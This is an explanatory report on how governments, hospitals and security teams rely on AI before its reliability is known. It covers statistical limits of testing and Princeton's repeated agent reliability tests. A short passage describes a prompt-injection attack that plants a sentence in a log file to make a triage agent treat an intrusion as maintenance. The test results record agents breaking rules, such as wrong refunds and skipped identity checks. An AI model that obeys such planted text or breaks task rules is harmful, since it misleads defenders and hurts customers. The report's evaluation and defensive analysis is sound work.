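# Relying on AI for vital information and security before its reliability is known

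## What is being handed to AI systems, and what reliability means

Governments, hospitals, utilities and companies now give AI systems work that clerks, analysts and watch officers used to do. Some of this work is a *vital information function*, which means working with records, summaries or data that an institution relies on for important decisions. An official deciding an asylum claim needs an accurate account of the interview, and a doctor adjusting a dose needs an accurate note of the last appointment. Other work is a *security function*, which means detecting, assessing or responding to threats to people, systems or a country. For example, an analyst may have to decide whether an unusual login at 3 a.m. came from an employee or an intruder.

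Institutions withstand many small errors in both vital information and security, but a rare large error can kill someone or leave an attacker inside a network for weeks, and often nobody recognises it as an error when it happens. Anyone who hands over such work therefore wants to know how often the system fails and how badly. That is hard to find out beforehand with current AI systems, largely because of how developers make them.

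### What institutions have handed over so far

Transcripts of British asylum interviews can run past 50 pages. In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested a tool that summarises them. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with the tool spent 23 minutes less per case on the transcripts, a 32% saving, and a sample of their decisions was about as good as those of colleagues without it. Technical specialists read every summary before any official saw it, and withdrew 9% because of inaccuracies or missing information.

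The tool had gone into regular use by 27 April 2026. The minister, Alex Norris, described the safeguards in a written answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026): officials must still read all the evidence, the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions, and it was still setting out a process for feedback on the tool. Norris did not mention having a specialist check each summary, which is how the pilot caught the faulty 9%.

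In January 2026, England's health service published a self-certified registry of 19 suppliers of software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) reports that the software saves up to two or three minutes per patient. A national rollout followed, as part of a programme described in NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*. The programme also includes a tool in the NHS App that asks patients about their symptoms and directs them to a family doctor, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care. The tool is due to reach all users of the app by April 2028. In its first trial, at one practice in Sussex, 29% fewer people queued on the phone, but the announcement doesn't give a figure for how often the tool sends seriously ill patients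 to a pharmacy.

Utilities have been more cautious. Workers at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California, use a generative AI tool to search millions of pages of regulatory documents, and the owner is installing the tool in stages, according to The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). The state's grid operator has tested an LLM-based assistant that looks for anomalies in requests to take power lines and generators out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by two of its staff, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, compares checking these requests to airport security, where one wrong entry can have serious consequences. In the pilot, the AI only advises, and human operators make the final decision.

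In security, the most common job handed to AI is *alert triage*, which means deciding which alarms to close and which to pass on. Security software raises far more alarms than analysts can investigate. Ramsey and Chakravarty's *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (2026) reports that Google's triage agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and does in 60 seconds what typically takes an analyst 30 minutes. Customers can also use it to close alerts automatically. These are the vendor's own figures for speed and volume, and Ramsey and Chakravarty do not report how often the agent's verdicts are wrong. CyberScoop's *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026) reports that officials of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American government networks, also put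 their biggest gains from AI automation "by far" in their own security operations.

The American government also publishes a list of its AI uses. The 2025 list had 3,611 entries, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Many of these help with routine office work. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 "high-impact" uses, in which an agency treats the AI's output as the principal basis for an outcome. It finds that more than 85% of those in operation lack some of the required information on risk controls. These systems may have been tested anyway, but an outsider cannot tell which ones were.

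Between 2024 and 2025, agencies moved 32 uses of AI out of the stricter class, including machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of them, the agencies' stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. But a tool that ranks incoming threats may well determine which ones an investigator never gets to, even if it formally decides nothing.

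### Why there is no design to check

Most of the newer tools in these examples run on a *large language model* (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that produces text and can choose actions. An ordinary program, such as one that calculates pensions, follows rules that a programmer wrote. If it pays somebody the wrong amount, an engineer can compare the code with the pension rules and find the faulty line.

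An LLM has no such lines. It consists of a network of simple calculating units and a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, that determine how strongly one unit affects another. Developers show the network billions or trillions of examples and have it predict, for instance, the next word. Whenever it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks prefer. The model learns to summarise an interview through this process. No one writes down what a good summary must contain, so no part of the model corresponds to a rule such as "never leave out an account of torture".

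The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that researchers often cannot trace how an AI model's input led to its output. The training goal also covers only part of what developers want, since predicting text well is different from informing people accurately. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical threshold for reliability before they may operate, but computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantifiable assurance that these models will complete their tasks correctly every time. They can only observe how the models behave in tests and in use.

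An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as give answers. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation, then picks an action, such as a database search or a command that disconnects a computer. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which picks the next one. This repeats until the job is finished or somebody stops it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025 and kept rising into 2026, and CISA (2026) describes them as increasingly common in mission-critical environments. A person can read a chatbot's wrong answer and disbelieve it, but an agent may already have acted on its mistake, and its next steps build on that mistake.

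Some systems in the examples are of a different kind. CISA also uses a decision tree, a chain of tests that a person can in principle read through, to attach confidence scores to the threat warnings it shares with companies. How hard a system is to check depends a good deal on the technology it uses, and official lists of "AI uses" mix different technologies.

### Capability, reliability, security, availability

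People who call an AI system "good" at a task, such as triaging security alerts, may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

*Capability* is whether an AI system can do a task at all, such as recognising a break-in when given the record of a real one. A demonstration or a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) is enough to establish this. Current models are very capable and have become more so within months.

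*Reliability* is how consistently and predictably the system does its task under real conditions, and how bad its failures are. The agent may recognise the break-in on Monday and dismiss the same evidence on Tuesday because the log entries arrive in a different order. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that general-purpose models give inconsistent outputs to identical or similar inputs. It also describes an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so a buyer could not have told the two versions apart by their scores. Reliability should therefore be measured separately from accuracy, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026)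 proposes.

*Security* is whether the system holds up against somebody who wants it to fail. Ordinary use hits a system's weak spots rarely and by accident, but an attacker looks for one and then uses it every time, so the failure rate in normal operation is little guide to how often the system will fail under attack. Attacks on LLMs can be written in plain language. In an attack called *prompt injection*, an intruder might plant a sentence in a log file or an email that instructs the agent to treat what follows as routine maintenance.

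*Availability* is whether the system can be used when somebody needs it. The triage agent may depend on a model that another company runs in a distant data centre. If the connection drops during an attack, the agent can't help, however good its record is. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian government's cyber security agency, tells organisations to test how their defence would continue if the AI tools fail or are compromised.

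### How much the system may do by itself

The same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on what its owner lets it do. Five degrees of delegation cover most cases.

| Degree | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Finds or condenses material for a person | Asylum interview summaries; document search at Diablo Canyon |
| Recommends | Proposes a judgement or a next step | The California grid operator's maintenance assistant |
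| Acts after approval | Prepares an action and waits for a person to allow it | A programming agent that asks before each command |
| Acts alone, reversibly | Takes actions that somebody can undo | Closing an alert that an analyst can reopen |
| Acts alone, irreversibly | Takes actions that nobody can undo | Sending an email to a customer |

The Australian Signals Directorate advises that a person should approve high-impact actions, and that AI should act alone only when the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. In May 2026, it and five partner agencies went further on AI agents, advising organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

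Even an action that is easy to reverse may not be reversed in time, though. An analyst can reopen a closed alert with one click, but only if something prompts them to look, and by then the intruder may have copied the files. The lower degrees are not automatically safe either. A system that only writes summaries takes no action, but if a summary omits a decisive fact and the official trusts it, the result is the same as if the system had made the decision.

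There is little evidence on how often AI systems in actual use act without human involvement or do things that can't be undone. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examined almost a million actions by agents that run on its Claude models. Of these actions, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are fairly reassuring, but with large reservations. Claude itself classified the actions, the sample covers a single supplier, and nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where undoing things is routine. The figures for hospitals and security teams may be quite different.

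### Why institutions go ahead, and how reliance gets ahead of the evidence

The most obvious reason to hand work to AI is that asylum officials, grid engineers and security analysts all face more material than they can read carefully. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that relying heavily on manual work makes it hard to investigate threats and maintain consistent coverage. Tired people make mistakes too, so it is fair to compare AI with them rather than with perfection. Money is another reason. The English health service is investing £10 billion in technology and data, including AI, over three years and expects £41 billion in benefits over a decade.

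Cyber attackers also use AI to find weaknesses and write tools faster, which leaves defenders less time. Ramsey and Chakravarty cite an industry estimate that attackers now start exploiting a software flaw, on average, seven days *before* the maker releases a fix, and another that organisations take a median of 43 days to install fixes completely. During those weeks, the defenders' main protection is to notice intruders, and a team that spends half an hour on each alert will notice them late. Waiting for better evidence about the AI therefore carries risk too, and refusing to use it should not be treated as the safe default.

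An institution often tries an AI system on ordinary cases first, and it does well. As staff see it continue to do well, they check it less and allow it to do more. Their trust is based on its average performance, but the serious harm comes from rare failures, which the trial was too short to include and daily use may not reveal.

Anthropic's data show the middle of this sequence among programmers. New users of its programming agent let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent. That may be right for programming, where running faulty code often reveals the fault.

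A wrongly closed alert gives no such signal. One of the Australian Signals Directorate's illustrative scenarios has an organisation gradually building confidence in an AI platform's ability to suppress false alarms. Analysts in that position see the alerts that the platform passes on. They do not see the real attack among those it suppressed, unless they go back and sample them, and the scenario includes no such step. (The same guidance does say elsewhere that vendor claims and limited testing are not enough.)

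Information work has the same difficulty. The Home Office logged 334 cases with its summarising tool, enough to measure a saving of 23 minutes. A fault that spoils one summary in a thousand would probably not have appeared in those cases, but it would appear about a hundred times in 100,000 cases.

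## How much testing it takes to establish a low failure rate

Specialists withdrew 9% of the summaries in the Home Office's 334 cases. Even if none had been faulty, the tool could still have had a failure rate above zero. A few lines of algebra show how high that rate could have been, and the result limits what anyone can learn from testing a system before relying on it.

### What a clean test record shows

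Let p be the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a system fails on one occasion when somebody needs it. The system gets through one trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, it gets through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. A sceptical buyer looks for the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

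(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. For 334 cases without a failure, the bound is 0.9%. The buyer could not tell from the record whether the tool was perfect or spoiled one summary in 111.

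In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and applies it to AI safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the same calculation for AI that reads figures off financial documents. To support an error rate below one in 1,000, the system would have to read about 2,995 critical entries without a mistake.

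| Claim | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | about 3,000 demands | about 4,600 demands |
| At most 1 failure in 100,000 demands | about 300,000 demands | about 460,000 demands |
| At most 1 failure per billion hours | about 340,000 years | about 525,000 years |

The software in the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was required to have a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000, according to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, report that the requirement was originally one in 10,000, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough,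 partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulator accepted this figure based on how the makers had built and analysed the code. Engineers ran the large, representative test that confirmed it only after the reactor had its licence.

One failure in 100,000 can be a reasonable standard even for office or security work. At that rate, an alert-triage agent would have wrongly closed 50 of the 5 million alerts that Google reports.

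The figure of one failure per billion hours comes from civil aviation, where regulators require it of systems whose failure would be catastrophic. Engineers count hours instead of demands for equipment that runs continuously. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over a 30-year lifetime.

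Even a system ten times more reliable than required may not pass these tests. If the requirement is one failure in 1,000 demands and the system fails once in 10,000, it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once during the 3,000 trials. After one failure, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to make the same claim.

### Why very low rates stay out of reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a tester would wait to see an aircraft computer's first failure. They assumed a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one per billion hours. The wait is more than a million years with one copy of the system running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

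Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures, so removing them takes far more testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the results of an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after testers removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running. In a study of large IBM programs, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

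Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions almost never fail together. A voting system run once a second would then fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the same three versions could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Versions fail together because programmers make similar mistakes and some inputs are harder than others.

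Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which an assessor starts with a belief and revises it as evidence comes in. In their model, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for a further t hours with probability

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

where a and b describe what the assessor believed before the test. An assessor with no prior opinion has a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves t₀/(t₀ + t). Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. After 1,000 clean hours, then, the odds are even that the program lasts another 1,000.

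Suppose the assessor wants even odds that the system will run for another million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. With a = 1, the even-odds point after the test is b + t₀ hours, so b has to be 999,000. Since b is also the even-odds point before the test, the assessor must already have given the system even odds of running for 999,000 hours without failing. The test raises that figure by only 1,000 hours.

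A developer's good record provides less of that prior confidence than one might expect. If all n systems produced by a method have succeeded, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still about an 8% chance that the eleventh system will not succeed. This estimate holds only if the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

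This argument concerns what people can know before they rely on a system, and it doesn't show that the systems are bad. Littlewood points to airliners whose service records later bore out the claims made for them, and to the Ariane 5 rocket, where equally competent engineers were wrong. The argument matters much less when the reliability requirement is modest. Kaur calculates that 299 trials without a failure are enough for a rate of one in 100, and Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where people make enough errors that even a moderately dependable machine could lower the risk.

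About twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the basic message of their earlier paper was still valid. They rejected the fixed numerical ceiling that others had read into that paper, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the test set-up was realistic and whether the *oracle*, the procedure that decides if an answer is right, could be trusted. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for Sizewell B's whole protection system.

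### What breaks the calculation for AI

Running many trials of a language model is often easy. A security team can replay 300,000 old alerts through a triage agent on many computers at once. But 3/n holds only if the trials resemble real use, do not influence each other, test one unchanging system and are graded correctly. These assumptions were already hard to satisfy for reactor software. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that reliability means the same thing for language models, but that each assumption becomes harder to satisfy.

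The *operational profile* is the mix of situations that a system handles in real use. Reactor engineers can describe theirs fairly well, because a limited number of things can go wrong in a plant. The profile of a model that summarises interviews is harder to describe, because dialects, interpreters and life stories vary so much. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were like the first set and the rest were like the second, the model would answer about 87% correctly. With the opposite mix, it would answer about 59% correctly. Wording also affects accuracy. In another experiment, format changes that kept the meaning the same shifted the accuracy of an older, small model by up to 76 percentage points.

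Kaur compared two well-known sets of safety-test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the test prompts may still resemble those of real attackers. If test cases differ from real ones, a clean result bounds the failure rate only on the test cases, unless some further argument links the two. Real cases also change after the test. An asylum tool tested on one year's applicants will have to handle different countries and different kinds of persecution the next year.

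Trials that resemble each other provide less information than the same number of independent trials. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of related trials and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree. If a tester writes 25 variations on each of 120 scenarios, and ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but it is certain that related trials count for less than their number. An agent's trials may also share a memory, a document collection or an earlier conversation, any of which can cause many failures at once.

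After a fix to safety-critical software, Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat the program as new and count only the failure-free running since then, because the fix may have introduced a worse fault. For a language model, the obvious change is a new set of weights, but Zhao also counts changes to the standing instructions, the documents the model searches, the filters and the routing of requests. The supplier may alter some of these without the customer noticing. An institution that checks 100 real cases a day needs a month for 3,000 trials and more than eight years for 300,000, and few AI products stay the same for even eight months.

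Grading errors can make a system look more or less reliable than it is. If a grader catches only half of the failures, n trials with no recorded failures support an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n. If the grader wrongly marks one good answer in 200 as a failure, 3,000 trials produce about 15 false failures, enough to hide the three real ones expected from a system that fails once in 1,000. Some questions have a definite answer, such as whether a reactor should have shut down, but judging whether a summary leaves out something decisive takes an expert who has read the whole transcript, and experts are slow and disagree. Testers therefore often use another language model as the grader, but these models give higher scores to longer answers and to answers like their own, and Zhao warns that agreement between graders cannot reveal a bias they share. Google's 5 million alerts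 would be a large enough test if someone had independently established which verdicts were right.

Attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random, so a prompt injection that works once in 100,000 random situations may work nearly every time in a real attack. Testers can imitate attackers, but Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred.

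The strength of the evidence from such a campaign depends on how well it separates weak systems from sound ones. If it breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones, a single campaign that fails to break a system multiplies the odds that the system is sound by nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to give equally strong evidence that the harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. To measure the 90% figure, though, testers must try their method on a model with a known weakness, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes that figure.

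### What can stand in for more testing

If failures concentrate in recognisable kinds of case, testers can sample those cases more often and then weight the results back to their normal frequency. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for mathematics problems generated from templates. The method separated models that all looked nearly perfect. On one template, a small open model from OpenAI failed 0.025% of the time and a specialised mathematics model 0.061%. Where a model did not fail, the upper bound on its failure rate was about five in a million. This is a real advance for tasks that, like these problems, a computer can generate and grade without limit. Testers also have to know how often each kind of case occurs, and weighting cannot make up for cases nobody thought to include.

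*Conservative Bayesian* methods deal with weak prior beliefs by assuming the worst case consistent with them. Bishop and colleagues ask an expert for a single judgement, such as 99% confidence that the failure probability is below some value y. If the expert's doubt is x, the worst case is a probability of 1 − x that the failure probability is exactly y and a probability of x that the system is certain to fail. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most x + y − xy. To claim a failure probability of one in 1,000 from a belief that it is below one in 10,000, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident, and the remaining doubt would still account for most of the one in 1,000.

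Trials without failures quickly lower the worst-case failure rate because they rule out very unreliable systems. If an expert is 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 2,000 demands, the worst-case rate is about one in 95 before testing and one in 1,745 after only 50 demands without a failure. It can never fall below one in 2,000 unless the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults.

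Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption of independence, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. The mathematics would work equally well for a language model, but the 99% would be hard to justify. An expert on reactor software can base it on a specification, a reviewed design and an analysis of the code, while an expert on a learned model has none of these for the learned part. It is also hard to claim that a model might be perfect when it gives inconsistent answers to identical inputs.

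An *assurance case* sets out in writing a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions that connect them, so that a critic can attack each step. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a survey of which classical methods still work, recommend writing one before a system gets more autonomy. Theirs specifies the intended function, the conditions of use, what counts as a failure, the tests and the monitoring. When the model, its documents or its tools change, the affected evidence expires. The format carries over to AI almost unchanged, and it would expose gaps such as a missing definition of failure, but it cannot replace the evidence it organises. Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that combining a long test without failures with a good development record gives more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

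Evidence from real use avoids the problem of unrealistic test conditions. Pan and colleagues studied such evidence for driverless cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Companies testing the cars had to report each time a car left autonomous mode and how far the cars had driven. Failures per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. Once the analysis allowed for failures coming in clusters, Waymo's apparent fall of 2% a month could have been due to chance.

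All of this depends on knowing the mileage. For AI agents, the equivalent would be task-hours or tool calls, but Pan and colleagues know of no collection of field records that includes both these and the failures. Existing registers of AI incidents help explain what goes wrong but cannot show how often. Field records also include only the failures that somebody notices. The car data missed dangerous driving that did not lead to a takeover, and a wrongly closed alert is even easier to miss.

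Backups offer the largest gain on paper. Littlewood considers a complex main system with a very simple second one behind it. Engineers may never show that the second system fails less than once in a million demands, but it may be simple enough for them to be 99% confident that it has no faults. If they cautiously assume that a faulty backup fails every time the main system does, and that the backup's having a fault is unrelated to when the main system fails, then

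P(both fail) = P(main system fails) × P(backup has a fault)

If a main system fails once in 10,000 demands and its backup has a 1% chance of being faulty, multiplying the two gives a failure rate of one in a million for the pair. No feasible test of the pair could establish that rate directly.

The scheme works for a language model if somebody can write the simple backup. For alerts about an administrator's account, the backup could be a fixed rule that no agent may close them. No simple program can check whether a summary of a 50-page interview is complete. A second language model could try, but it is not simple and cannot plausibly be faultless. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, an example of *common-cause failure*.

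Formal proof has a similar limit. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input, including an attacker's. Littlewood and Strigini object that the proof may contain an error and that the specification may not capture what people need. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

Nobody has such a specification for a good summary or a correct verdict, but people can write one for the ordinary software around an LLM. Pan and colleagues want every tool call, request for credentials and outgoing message to pass through a separate checkpoint that the agent cannot alter. A program that compares each command with a list of permitted ones is small enough that proving it correct is realistic, and the proof still holds when the model changes. With such a proof, a hospital could be confident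 that an agent will never disconnect a machine outside the permitted list, although the agent could still disconnect the wrong machine on the list.

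## What repeated tests of AI agents show

Only tests can show how often an agent disconnects the wrong machine, and most published tests give an agent each task once. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task each time it tries, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. The 99.97% is evidence that the agent can do the task, but the 33% is more relevant to a hospital that runs the same task every morning.

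Six researchers at Princeton University ran 15 AI models on the same tasks many times for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers found large gains in accuracy and much smaller gains in reliability, though some of the scores have more than one explanation.

### How the Princeton team ran the tests

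The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running small programs, often in several steps. People get more than 90% of such questions right. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and makes changes or refunds. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept the remaining 26.

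The team ran each task five times under identical conditions, with the models' built-in randomness switched off where the supplier allowed it. Results still varied, partly because a busy server can round numbers slightly differently from an idle one. The team then reworded each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and changed date formats and the names of data fields. They also simulated faults such as timeouts, with a 0.2 probability for each tool call. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, searched the transcript for broken rules, such as a refund that was too large or a skipped identity check. The tests included no deliberate attacks, so the results cover only ordinary variation and accidents.

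### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

The team took these four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people.

*Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five of five attempts gets a consistency score of 1, while four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because people can at least plan around an agent that always fails at the same task. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) treats inconsistency as a security weakness even when no model is compromised. A customer the agent refuses can ask again, and if the agent wrongly approves one request in ten,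 a customer who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting approval. The document also reports that ten journalists asked New York City's official chatbot the same question and got different, incorrect answers.

The team measures *robustness* by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75.

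*Predictability* is whether a user can judge an agent's results from its confidence, and it has two parts. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and success rate. The team groups runs by stated confidence, averages the gaps between confidence and success rate, and subtracts the result from 1. If an agent that reviews code reports 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time, the gap is 0.35 and the score is 0.65. *Discrimination* is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The team pairs every success with every failure, and the score is the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Confidence assigned at random would score about 0.5. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the 30% that failed.

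*Safety* here means how often the agent breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

The safety score is 1 minus the risk, which is the share of runs in which an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity of the violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its airline runs, with an average severity of 0.6, so its risk was 0.038 and its safety score was 0.96.

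However, multiplying probability by severity gives the same score, 0.04, to a 4% chance of a severe violation and a 16% chance of a trivial one. The team therefore reports safety separately and averages only the other three dimensions in its overall reliability score. Pan and colleagues add that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so a short test can greatly underestimate the average severity.

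### What improved and what did not

The team publishes its scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website. The table compares one of the oldest models with two recent ones on the 26 airline tasks, with data from the pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
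|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs without a broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |

The consistency score rose by only 0.07 in the two years of development between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. The comparison is fair because the formula treats success and failure alike, and Claude 3 Haiku failed in 79.5% of its runs while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5%. The published airline figures fit three runs of each task (78 in all) rather than the five in the paper's protocol (130 in all), since 79.5% is 62 runs out of 78 and no whole number of runs out of 130 gives it. If each task was run three times, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so even the small difference in their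 scores comes from very few tasks.

On the GAIA questions, consistency fell from 0.84 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.60 for GPT-5.5, according to Princeton University's GAIA *Benchmark* page. Claude 3 Haiku's score makes it look better than it is, because it got 87% of its answers wrong and an agent that fails nearly every question has little room to vary. But GPT-5.5's score does show a weakness, since it means the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on at least 40% of the questions. Other recent models did better, and the highest score was 0.84.

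Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team explains this by saying that a larger model can approach a task in more ways and does not always use the same one. Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to say what an agent normally does.

Calibration improved far more, from 0.33 to 0.89 on the airline tasks, but much of this gain may simply reflect better accuracy. According to the paper, all the agents were overconfident on these tasks. If so, an agent's average confidence is its success rate plus its calibration gap, which comes to between 87% and 91% for all three models in the table. GPT-5.5 was about as confident as the other two but was right more often. Better accuracy does not fully explain the gain on GAIA. GPT-5.2 answered only a third of the questions there correctly but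 scored 0.81 for calibration, so its average confidence cannot have been much above 50%.

Discrimination, the separate skill of predicting which tasks will fail, improved only on the airline tasks. On GAIA it was 0.73 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.76 for GPT-5.5. Institutions often plan to let an agent handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person. The team tested this by keeping only the runs in which an agent's confidence was highest. On the airline tasks, that worked no better than choosing runs at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA it worked to some extent for most models.

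Recent models break rules much less often than older ones. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline runs, ten times as often as GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5's violations were only slightly less severe on average, at 0.6 compared with 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku. Both averages are above medium severity, though GPT-5.5's comes from only about five runs. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

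Rewording lowered accuracy more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. On GAIA, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 33% to about 24%, and GPT-5.5's from 63% to about 57%. The team suggests this is because an airline request leads to one of a few valid actions however the customer phrases it, while an agent that reads an open question slightly differently can run a different web search and build on the misunderstanding. Much of the information work that institutions hand over to AI, such as searching a plant's regulatory documents, looks more like GAIA in this respect.

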